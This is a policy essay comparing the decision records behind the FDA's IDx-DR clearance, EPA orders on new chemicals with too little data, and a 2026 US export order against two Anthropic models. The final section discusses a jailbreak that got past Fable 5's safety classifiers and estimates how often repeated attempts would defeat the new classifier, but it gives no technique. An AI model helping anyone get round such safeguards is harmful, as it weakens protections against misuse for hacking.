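The FDA restricted IDx-DR to adults with diagnosed diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one camera, the Topcon NW400. It warned that the software does not look for glaucoma or any other eye disease. If the software gives no result even after drops have widened the pupils, the patient may have a sight-threatening condition and should see a specialist. The FDA also recorded that it had used no data on children and had received no specific information on patients' views.

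When the FDA weighed the benefits and risks, it named missed disease as the main risk and called it low because of the software's "high accuracy". That is generous, as the software missed 25 of 198 cases, about one in eight. More reassuringly, it detected everyone with a more advanced grade of retinopathy, although it missed 3 of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina.

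The FDA also argued that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a repeat test would probably catch a missed case, and that patients should be having annual eye examinations anyway. This argument conflicts with the main benefit the agency claimed for the device, which was reaching people in primary care who might otherwise go without screening, many of whom presumably skip the annual examination. The argument depends heavily on patients coming back, and the FDA offered no evidence that they would.

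The decision may still have been right. Someone who would otherwise have had no eye test loses little from a missed diagnosis, unless the negative result persuades them not to return. If the FDA had made this argument, readers would have known that the important figure is the share of patients who return after a negative result.

### How one decision became the procedure

By granting the request, the FDA created a new Class II type, the "retinal diagnostic software device". Any later device of this type must meet the special controls that the FDA wrote for IDx-DR:

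1. The maker documents the software, its algorithms, its cybersecurity and the effects of component failures, based on a full hazard analysis.
2. Clinical data show sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under expected conditions of use, with confidence intervals, and show how results vary between users and cameras.
3. The maker provides training in taking good images.
4. Tests with users show what effect the training has.
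5. A protocol describes how large a technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
6. The labelling includes instructions, warnings and a summary of the clinical results, and states that follow-up care is critical.

Most of these requirements match something IDx had already done, so the FDA in effect asks competitors for much the same kinds of evidence. IDx had three operators photograph the eyes of 24 people ten times each, using two cameras of the same model, and the software's results agreed 99.6 percent of the time. IDx also supplied a protocol for deciding which changes to the algorithm would need a new 510(k).

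The first control on clinical data sets no minimum score. The effect can be seen in AEYE-DS, a later device that the FDA found substantially equivalent in November 2022. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* provides the device's figures.

| | IDx-DR (2018) | AEYE-DS (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Route | De Novo | 510(k) |
| People in the trial | 900 | 531 |
| Sensitivity target | 85.0% | Above 82% |
| Sensitivity result | 87.4% | 93.0% |
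| Specificity target | 82.5% | Above 87% |
| Specificity result | 89.5% | 91.4% |

AEYE Health set a lower target for sensitivity than IDx did and a higher one for specificity, and comfortably exceeded both. If the FDA had set a fixed minimum in 2018, it might soon have been too low. Because it didn't, later makers know what they must measure but not what result is good enough.

IDx, later renamed Digital Diagnostics, used the new route too. Its *510(k) Summary* (2020) lists the original IDx-DR as the predicate for a new version. Makers can also use new submissions to remove earlier limits. For example, AEYE-DS gained approval for a second camera, the Optomed Aurora, according to Innolitics.

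The FDA's original judgement about a type of device carries over to later applicants, along with its checklist. The FDA expects to weigh benefits against risks in only a limited set of 510(k) decisions. In most, staff compare the device with its predicate, so they have little reason to ask again whether patients return for another test. The agency warns, however, that the appropriate weight for benefits and risks can change once a device is no longer the first of its kind. That warning would have more effect if the special controls included a date for reviewing the original decision.

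### What the public summary leaves out

The IDx-DR summary is much better than the NRC's record on Davis-Besse. Outsiders can recalculate the main results and see how the FDA proposed to control each risk it identified. But it has no rating of the overall uncertainty, no list of key assumptions and no mention of whether reviewers disagreed. At the time, Section 517A did not cover De Novo decisions, and the detailed 2019 worksheet did not exist.

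The summary also contains no information about the images that IDx used to train the software. These matter because AI software may do worse on patients unlike those in its training data. The trial partly addresses this concern, since it tested the finished product on newly enrolled people, and the FDA reported that race had no significant effect on the results. But only 1.6 percent of participants, about 14 people, were Asian, and perhaps three or four of them had the disease. A trial of this size could not have detected even a large drop in sensitivity for that group.

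Predictive values raise a similar problem. In the trial, 73 percent of people with a positive result had the disease, but IDx had deliberately recruited people at higher risk. At a clinic where 10 percent of patients have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 87 correct positives and 94 false ones per 1,000 patients, so fewer than half of the positive results would be right. The FDA adjusted sensitivity and specificity for the recruitment method but published no adjusted predictive values, which doctors need when explaining a result.

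The FDA has defended its approach to documentation mainly in general terms. When it issued the draft uncertainty guidance in September 2018, it said it wanted a "more systematic accounting" of how it treats uncertainty. The agency expects the worksheet to help applicants understand favourable decisions, but reviewers' reasoning goes into the public summary only "in certain cases". An uncertainty rating or a list of assumptions would not usually reveal a trade secret, so confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold either, though it is a fair reason to withhold source code or a company's images.

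## New chemicals and the finding of insufficient information

Under US law, missing information about a new industrial chemical is a reason for stricter control, much as it is for medical devices. Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must make a finding on each new chemical before a company can manufacture it. If the EPA finds that it has too little information, it must issue an order restricting the chemical.

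Under LIC-504 the default is the opposite, and a reactor that meets the rules keeps running.

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 and strengthened section 5 in 2016. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, called the old rules a "Catch-22". Before the EPA could require tests, it had to show that a chemical might pose a risk or that people or the environment would be heavily exposed to it, which was hard to do without test data. Before 2016, the EPA typically completed reviews for only about 20 percent of the notices it received and dropped the rest, according to *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023), an audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General. Since then, the EPA has had to make a finding on every notice.

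### The five findings

A company must send the EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. Under the U.S. Code, the notice must include any health and environmental data the company holds and describe any other data it can reasonably find out about. Section 5 does not generally require the company to run new tests first. The EPA then has 90 days, which it can extend by up to 90 more, to reach one of five findings:

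| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | The EPA must restrict or ban it |
| Information is insufficient for a reasoned evaluation | The EPA must issue an order restricting or banning it |
| Without sufficient information, the chemical may present an unreasonable risk | As above |
| Companies will make large quantities, with substantial releases or human exposure | As above |
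| The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk | The company may start without restrictions |

The second finding requires only a lack of information, while the third also requires some reason to suspect harm. When the EPA judges whether a risk is unreasonable, it must disregard costs and consider people who are especially exposed or susceptible.

If the EPA misses the deadline, the company does not get automatic approval and must still wait for the agency to make a finding. The EPA normally has to refund the company's fee. GAO found that from 2017 to 2022 the EPA completed fewer than 10 percent of these reviews within 90 days.

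### From missing data to an order

The second finding leads to an order as follows:

1. The EPA finds that it cannot make a reasoned evaluation with the information it has.
2. It notifies the manufacturer of this finding in writing and issues an order at least 45 days before the review period ends. That means by day 45 of an ordinary review, or day 135 of a fully extended one.
3. The order takes effect when the review period ends. It bans or limits the manufacture, use or disposal of the chemical as far as necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk.
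4. Unless the order is a ban, the company may start work, even while it is still producing data the EPA has required, but only in compliance with the order.
5. Within 90 days of issuing the order, the EPA considers whether to write a significant new use rule. If it decides not to, it publishes its reasons.

The last step is needed because an order binds only the company that sent the notice. Under a significant new use rule, any company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before using the chemical in a way the rule covers. The rule typically covers the activities that the order prohibits, as the EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* explains.

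An order can require tests, protective equipment, warning labels or limits on releases to air, water and land. The EPA usually negotiates the terms with the company. It tells the company its tentative conclusion, and the company can dispute that conclusion or send more information. According to testimony in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024), an average case goes through two or three rounds of this, and staff must consider whatever the company sends, however late it arrives.

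The EPA rarely bans a new chemical outright. It completed 3,830 reviews between June 2016 and November 2022 and barred none of the chemicals from the market. The lack of bans may understate the law's effect, because a company that expects a ban can withdraw its notice. Still, missing information usually leads to conditions on a chemical's use and seldom keeps the chemical off the market until the data arrive.

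The EPA issued one order covering 18 notices based on a finding of insufficient information, according to a September 2024 filing in a federal appeals court, reproduced by ToxicDocs (2024). The agency determined that, without enough information for a reasoned evaluation, the substances "may present an unreasonable risk", and it attached a list of requirements. As the filing reports it, the finding follows the statute almost word for word and would fit nearly any chemical with little test data. To check such a decision, a reader needs to know which tests were missing, which similar chemicals staff relied on, and why these restrictions were enough.

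Section 5 itself requires the EPA to put little of this in writing. When the EPA clears a chemical, it must publish a statement of its finding, but the company can start manufacturing before the statement appears. When the EPA issues an order, it must notify the manufacturer of its finding. Neither provision mentions assumptions or uncertainty.

### Estimating hazard from similar chemicals

Step 3 is difficult because the EPA must choose restrictions strong enough to prevent an unreasonable risk just after finding that it cannot evaluate the risk properly. It therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the hazard.

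Assessors often have little or no test data on the new chemical, so they look for an analogue, an existing chemical with a similar structure. They use studies of the analogue to find a "point of departure", the lowest dose at which test subjects showed harmful effects. They can then compare that dose with the amount people are likely to absorb.

Take an invented solvent with no test data of its own. Workers would absorb 0.02 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight. One similar chemical harmed the fetuses of pregnant rats at 10 milligrams, and another did no harm below 50. The margins between the harmful dose and the workers' dose are

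10 ÷ 0.02 = 500 and 50 ÷ 0.02 = 2,500.

Suppose the assessor wants a margin of at least 1,000. This allows a factor of ten for differences between rats and people, another ten for differences among people, and a third because the margin is calculated from the lowest dose that caused harm, not from a harmless dose. The solvent meets this margin only with the second analogue. If the assessor chooses the first, an order could require gloves and ventilation that halve the workers' exposure, which would raise the margin to 1,000. The order could also require a test of the solvent itself, and the EPA could revise the restrictions when the results arrived.

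The choice of analogue is therefore a key assumption. But the EPA had no written guidance on how to choose the best one, according to testimony in the EPA Office of Inspector General's investigation. Staff relied partly on professional judgement, although the agency was working on objective measures. Staff can't avoid using judgement when no analogue is close, which makes it more important for the record to name the analogues they rejected as well as the one they used.

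### Altered assessments and untracked edits

In the summer of 2021, EPA scientists complained to the Inspector General through Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), a nonprofit group. They alleged that colleagues had altered risk assessments and overwritten the earlier versions, erasing comments that the agency's records policy required it to keep. They also said managers had used the 90-day deadline to pressure them into accepting unwarranted changes.

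The scientists said that managers had encouraged them to delete evidence of cancer, miscarriage and neurological problems from their assessments, and that managers had sometimes deleted it themselves (Lerner, 2024, *EPA Scientists Said They Were Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals*).

The Inspector General's 2023 audit did not examine whether the reviews of the chemicals named in the complaints had followed the rules, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the alleged alterations. It did find that such changes would have been hard to trace, because before September 2021 the EPA's software for new chemicals did not track edits to the documents behind its decisions. When the National Archives asked about unauthorised destruction of records, the agency said that staff sometimes saved changes over the original file by mistake. That may well be true, but nobody could easily tell a mistake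 from a deliberate deletion without an edit history.

The audit also found gaps in the instructions for staff. The division's own plan required yearly reviews of guidance, but of the 52 documents on exposure and hazard that auditors selected, 36 had not been reviewed within the past year, and 48 were unsigned or unfinished. There was no guidance on exposure assessments until staff wrote their own in 2020, and managers had still not signed it in September 2022.

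Another gap was in the records of scoping meetings, where staff decide how to assess a chemical and what the assessment will cover. General guidance advised that someone note any health concerns and final decisions, but no procedure set out how to record them. A reader of the final assessment might never learn that someone had raised a concern and the group had set it aside.

The EPA accepted all four of the audit's recommendations, which covered guidance, record-keeping, software faults and workload. It pointed out that on 17 September 2021 it had added a control that stops anyone from overwriting an earlier version of a document. A staff procedure for handling scientific disagreements had also been in place since 2022.

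The agency blamed the delays in writing guidance mainly on a lack of money. Congress had given it far more reviews to do, but its funding to carry out the Act had stayed flat for more than six years. At one point the programme had only two or three human health assessors, though by 2023 it had almost a dozen. A staff shortage is a good explanation for late reviews and unfinished guidance, but a weaker one for untracked edits, since ordinary office software has long been able to keep earlier versions of a document.

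### How managers treated dissent

The 2023 audit also looked at whether the EPA rewarded staff for speed. It found no 90-day target or review quota in employees' written performance standards, and no evidence that the agency rewarded quick assessments that found no risks. A year later, the Inspector General's investigations into individual scientists found that dissent had affected how managers rated those scientists.

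In a May 2020 case, managers asked a scientist to change the point of departure in an assessment to match the one used earlier for a similar chemical. Consistency is a reasonable aim, but two senior officials had revised the earlier value themselves. The scientist objected that the change would classify an effect on the fetus as an effect on the mother, and so would not protect against developmental harm. The published EPA Office of Inspector General report redacts names, but the staff who met to settle the matter seem to have sided with the scientist. One of the senior officials then wrote that they should let the scientist write up the assessment and "build the record of [ ] performance".

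At the time, the EPA had no process for documenting such disagreements, unlike the NRC with its non-concurrence process or the FDA with its duty under section 517A. The senior officials edited the drafts rather than ordering changes, and the scientists responded, until one side gave way. One official wrote that the scientists' refusal to use her approach could count as insubordination. These exchanges delayed the reviews and left no clear record of who had decided what.

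The investigators concluded that the scientist's rating for work on new chemicals was based mostly on explicit references to these disagreements. They found that the low rating and a withheld award violated the EPA's scientific integrity policy. They did not uphold a complaint about a promotion, because the successful candidate had stronger management experience. Across all five investigations, the EPA Office of Inspector General found retaliation against three scientists, and in one case also a violation of the Whistleblower Protection Act.

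EPA officials disputed the findings, saying that managers had judged a scientist's overall performance, including the ability to meet deadlines, according to Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds*. Disagreements did slow the reviews. But in the 2020 case, when investigators asked for evidence of late work unrelated to the disagreements, the EPA supplied none. PEER went further than the Inspector General, saying in *EPA Scientists Punished for Identifying Chemical Risks* (2024) that the EPA had punished PEER's clients for protesting against watered-down assessments. The Inspector General's finding of retaliation does not depend on whether the scientists were right about the chemicals.

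According to the testimony, cases closed faster when assessors found fewer hazards, because companies had less to dispute. Assessors with a backlog therefore had a reason to find fewer hazards, even if no manager asked them to.

### The dispute over the default

Manufacturers argue that the system keeps useful products off the market. The American Chemistry Council, their main trade association, says that the EPA stifles innovation by consistently missing its deadlines. Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA's New Chemicals Review Process* (2023) noted that the Inspector General's audit seemed to support many of the council's concerns. At a Senate hearing in March 2026, the Republican senator Kevin Cramer said that companies were delaying or abandoning safer alternatives in the US and investing in Europe and China instead, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical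 reviews; Dems cite health risks*.

National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) summarises the testimony of Richard Engler, a chemist at a law firm who spoke for an industry coalition. He argued that the phrase "may present" is so vague that the EPA finds a possible risk in the vast majority of new chemicals, and that a lack of data did not cause the delays. He said the agency restricts even biodegradable substances that are safe enough for its own Safer Choice list of ingredients.

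The Safer Choice example is a good argument against restricting nearly everything, because the EPA has judged those substances to be low-risk. Engler's claim about data is harder to accept. EPA staff told investigators that assessors often had almost no test data, and that the resulting guesswork caused many of the disagreements that delayed reviews. Companies also add to the delays when they send information late to contest a finding.

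Health and environmental groups make the opposite complaint, that the EPA has avoided its duty to issue orders. Toxic-Free Future credits the agency with issuing many orders in the first 18 months after the 2016 amendments. The dispute grew as the EPA then relied more on significant new use rules. EPA (2019) set out the same five possible findings in a document on its working approach. The Environmental Defense Fund (2020) replied that this approach continued an illegal practice of writing a rule for a chemical without first issuing an order, and that the practice had dramatically increased approvals without conditions.

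The legal argument is about uses that the company does not plan but the EPA can reasonably foresee. A significant new use rule makes companies notify the agency before they start such a use. The Environmental Defense Fund argued that if a foreseeable use may present an unreasonable risk, the EPA has to issue an order, and a rule cannot replace it. The text of section 5 favours this reading, because the agency "shall" issue an order after any of the three middle findings and considers a rule afterwards. A rule alone may protect people well enough when the only concern is an unplanned use. But it does not make the first manufacturer produce the missing data, which is much of the default's purpose.

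### Proposed changes in 2026

In January 2026, members of the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would weaken the default directly. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026), it would:

- make orders discretionary
- limit reviews to the uses that the company names in its notice
- allow a finding that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk only if the risk is "more likely than not" to occur
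- let the EPA exempt chemicals that another member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has approved

Together, the first and third changes would bring back much of the old Catch-22. Without test data, the EPA could rarely show that harm was more likely than not. The agency might still find the information insufficient, but it would no longer have to act on that finding. Companies would then have less reason to test their chemicals.

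Marrapese (2026) explains in *Proposed TSCA Amendments* that the Senate draft, released in February, concentrates on new chemicals, whereas the House draft would revise many parts of the Act. The Senate draft would sort chemicals into tiers, apparently to speed up some approvals, and add exemptions, such as those for chemicals made in small volumes or slightly less toxic than one already on sale. It would also replace the requirement that a chemical "will not present any unreasonable risk", a phrase section 5 uses for test-marketing exemptions, with the weaker requirement that it is not likely to present such a risk.

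Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemical safety office under President Biden, told senators that parts of the draft, such as a quicker route for chemicals very similar to known ones, could help. But she warned that other parts could stop the EPA from getting the data it needs, and said that about a quarter of the agency's staff had left in the past year. In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

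Congress put off the amendments as the midterm elections approached. A spending law signed on 2 September 2026 extended the EPA's power to charge fees under the Act only until 11 December (National Law Review, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). For now, the EPA must still issue an order when it lacks sufficient information.

The EPA could review new chemicals faster without changing the default. In January 2025 GAO called for a systematic process to manage the programme and assess its performance (Bergeson & Campbell, *GAO Recommends EPA's New Chemicals Program Develop a Systematic Process*, 2025). By mid-2026 the EPA had slightly reduced its backlog of notices but was falling further behind on its deadlines under the Act as a whole (National Law Review, *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, 2026). Written rules for choosing analogues would probably let companies predict which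 tests the EPA would want and run them before sending a notice, and leave assessors with fewer arguments to settle from scratch.

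## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their developer, the US company Anthropic, shut both off for all customers that evening, and the department withdrew the restriction 18 days later. The department had no procedure for AI models comparable to the one the EPA follows when it restricts a chemical because it has too little information. Congress wrote that procedure, which includes a deadline and a written finding. Most of what outsiders know about the department's reasons comes from leaked letters, unnamed officials and Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake.

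### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic had said that its Mythos models were too dangerous for the general public because they were good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 it gave the first version only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which run on the same underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking.

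By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers.

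The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could let foreign nationals in any country use either model. This included its own foreign employees in the US. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had taken both models offline for everyone.

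On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 stayed under restriction, so the model with fewer safeguards became available first. This sequence makes sense because the government could choose who used Mythos 5, but for Fable 5 it could rely only on the safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

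### What Lutnick wrote

The first letter was private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

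News agencies emphasized different aspects of the letter, but their accounts are compatible. Bloomberg reported, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Lutnick named a kind of risk because the regulation requires one, but he gave no facts showing that it existed. As the Harvard Law Review essay points out, he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would make possible.

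He also did not explain how Anthropic could get the restriction lifted. The company could apply for individual licences through an online portal, and the requirement would last until the department sent another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

The later letters were slightly more detailed. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he listed Anthropic's undertakings to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and standards for releases, and report malicious activity (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*).

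Lutnick also announced the withdrawal on X. He attributed it to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, carried out by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. The word "now" implies that the risks had changed since 12 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

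### What officials told reporters

Officials gave the press other reasons. In the first report, Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the department had acted because another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos and because Anthropic would not pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Another official told the Financial Times that patching the jailbreak could end the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

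These two conditions for lifting the order imply different reasons for issuing it. If the problem was a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic could fix it. But if government computers were vulnerable to a model this capable, nothing Anthropic did to Fable 5 would help much, and the order was a way to buy time.

A third explanation for the order was Anthropic's behaviour. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said that dealing with it had created a lack of trust. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call gave no details, only a request to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*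 (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. This is consistent with both sides' accounts, since a company can decline to withdraw a product immediately and still be willing to fix it.

None of these explanations accounts for the whole order. A jailbreak of Fable 5 is no obvious reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and was available only to vetted partners. An earlier dispute better explains the restriction on Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request.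 The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before the release of Fable 5.

This history also fits the legal ground of diversion to foreign military intelligence much better than the jailbreak does. The letters do not show whether it was the main reason for the order or whether the jailbreak gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

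Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the fullest explanation on the record when he testified to a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny Jassy's role and said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. Yet Lutnick had credited BIS with the evaluation that led to the withdrawal. Perhaps CAISI studied the models while BIS judged who might get hold of them, but neither official explained how the work was divided.

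### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the jailbreak gave Fable 5 users hacking abilities they could not get elsewhere, a factual question that someone could test.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order. The company said that the model had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find, and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

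On 30 June Anthropic said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But it said that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration, and that three less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify all the same flaws.

If these tests are sound, denying Fable 5 to an attacker who knew about the jailbreak would have made little difference, because the attacker could have used another model. This is the best argument against the order. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance it received. The amount of guidance matters because finding a flaw unaided takes more capability than finding it after being pointed to the right file.

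The jailbreak was also evidence about how well the safeguards worked. Outsiders had got past them within days, and Anthropic itself considered the model underneath Fable 5 too dangerous to release widely. An official could reasonably have worried more about what the next jailbreak would expose than about the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic answered that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. It expected narrow jailbreaks and relied on defence in depth to limit the damage.

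The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the failures occur. If one attempt in 100 gets through, and each attempt is independent of the others, someone who tries 100 times has a

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent

chance of succeeding at least once. If the classifier fails only on certain unusual requests, repetition gains the attacker nothing. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also looks for patterns of misuse. The classifier has a cost as well, because it blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

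Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards, the department's own testers rated Fable 5's protections more highly than the order implied. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. A published CAISI assessment, even with the technical details removed, would show whether either claim is accurate and whether the testers formed their view before or after 12 June.

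### The public record compared with a decision record

The table sorts what is known by source. A classified or internal record may well exist and fill some of the gaps.

| Element | Lutnick's letters and public post | Press reports, Anthropic's statements and testimony | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options considered | None | Officials first asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw the models | Whether they considered restricting Fable 5 alone, or only users in certain countries |
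| Driving factors | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | The jailbreak, Anthropic's response, the growing list of Mythos users, vulnerable government systems | Which of these mattered most |
| Evidence | None described | Amazon's report, Anthropic's tests of other models | What CAISI or the National Security Agency found before the order |
| Uncertainty | None described | The two sides disagreed about what the jailbreak exposed | How confident officials were, and what would have changed their minds |
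| Conditions for lifting | None on 12 June; three undertakings by Anthropic on 30 June | A patch, or hardened government systems | What test the models had to pass |

The largest gap is in the row on options. Lutnick relied on a regulation about a few countries to restrict foreign nationals from every country. A narrower order might have let Anthropic keep serving customers in, say, Canada or Japan, although the company would still have needed a way to tell where its users came from. Officials presumably knew that it had none. If they expected a worldwide shutdown, they were in effect deciding to cause one, and their reasons should have covered US hospitals, banks and software companies as well as foreign spies. Otherwise, they misjudged the order's main effect.

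The uncertainty is almost as poorly documented. A White House official told Politico that the government checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt that it had "proof". A jailbreak can exist without being dangerous, and the reports do not show whether the agency was asked to assess its existence or its danger.

The lack of stated reasons also left room for suspicion about the government's motives. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment, while others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were. Administration officials said the order was unrelated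 to the earlier dispute, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly linked the two. Outsiders cannot settle the question from the public record, just as GAO could not settle the dispute over the NRC's motives at Davis-Besse.

### The export control exemption

Export control law gives officials unusual freedom to act without explaining themselves. BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular export requires a licence, effective immediately. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and that they avoid the public notice and comment period that normally comes before a new rule.

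The Export Control Reform Act also appears to shield these decisions from the usual court review. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, apparently including the "arbitrary and capricious" test that NHTSA failed in *State Farm*. If so, a court could not send the order back merely because Lutnick had given no reasons. The executive order on "gold standard science" would not reliably make up for this, because it has a national security exemption.

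Judges can generally still hear a claim that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had no authority to issue the order. The withdrawal a week later probably left the court little to decide.

The claim about authority was serious. Export controls normally apply when someone sends goods, software or technical information abroad, or gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the US. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers. The model's weights, the numbers set during training that anyone would need to run a copy, stay on the company's servers.

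BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Mayer Brown found those opinions still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Rozenshtein thinks the government could also argue that some answers are controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. But that argument covers only certain dangerous answers, so it does not easily justify a ban on all of them.

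A court can review the Commerce Department's authority without reviewing its reasons. Had the lawsuit gone ahead, a judge might have decided what counts as an export without considering whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Under the apparent exemption, the department could win such a case and not have to produce a decision record.

### Speed and secrecy

Officials had good reasons to act quickly. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, anyone who discovered it could have used Fable 5 as a weapon while the department collected comments. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". The FAA could stop the danger from Boeing's battery by grounding the aircraft that carried it, but a stolen capability or a successful intrusion is much harder to reverse.

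They also had reasons for secrecy. Publishing how the jailbreak worked would have helped attackers use it, and publishing details of the government's own weaknesses would have helped them even more.

The need for speed can excuse an order issued without a full analysis, but the agency should still explain its decision afterwards. LIC-504 gives NRC staff a month to document their reasons, even when they find that the agency must act at once. A month after Lutnick's first letter, Anthropic had patched the jailbreak and the order was no longer in force. By then, the department could have described the options it had considered and how sure it had been without helping anyone attack a computer. When asked about the decision at a public hearing a few days later, Kessler said little more than that the government makes its own assessments.

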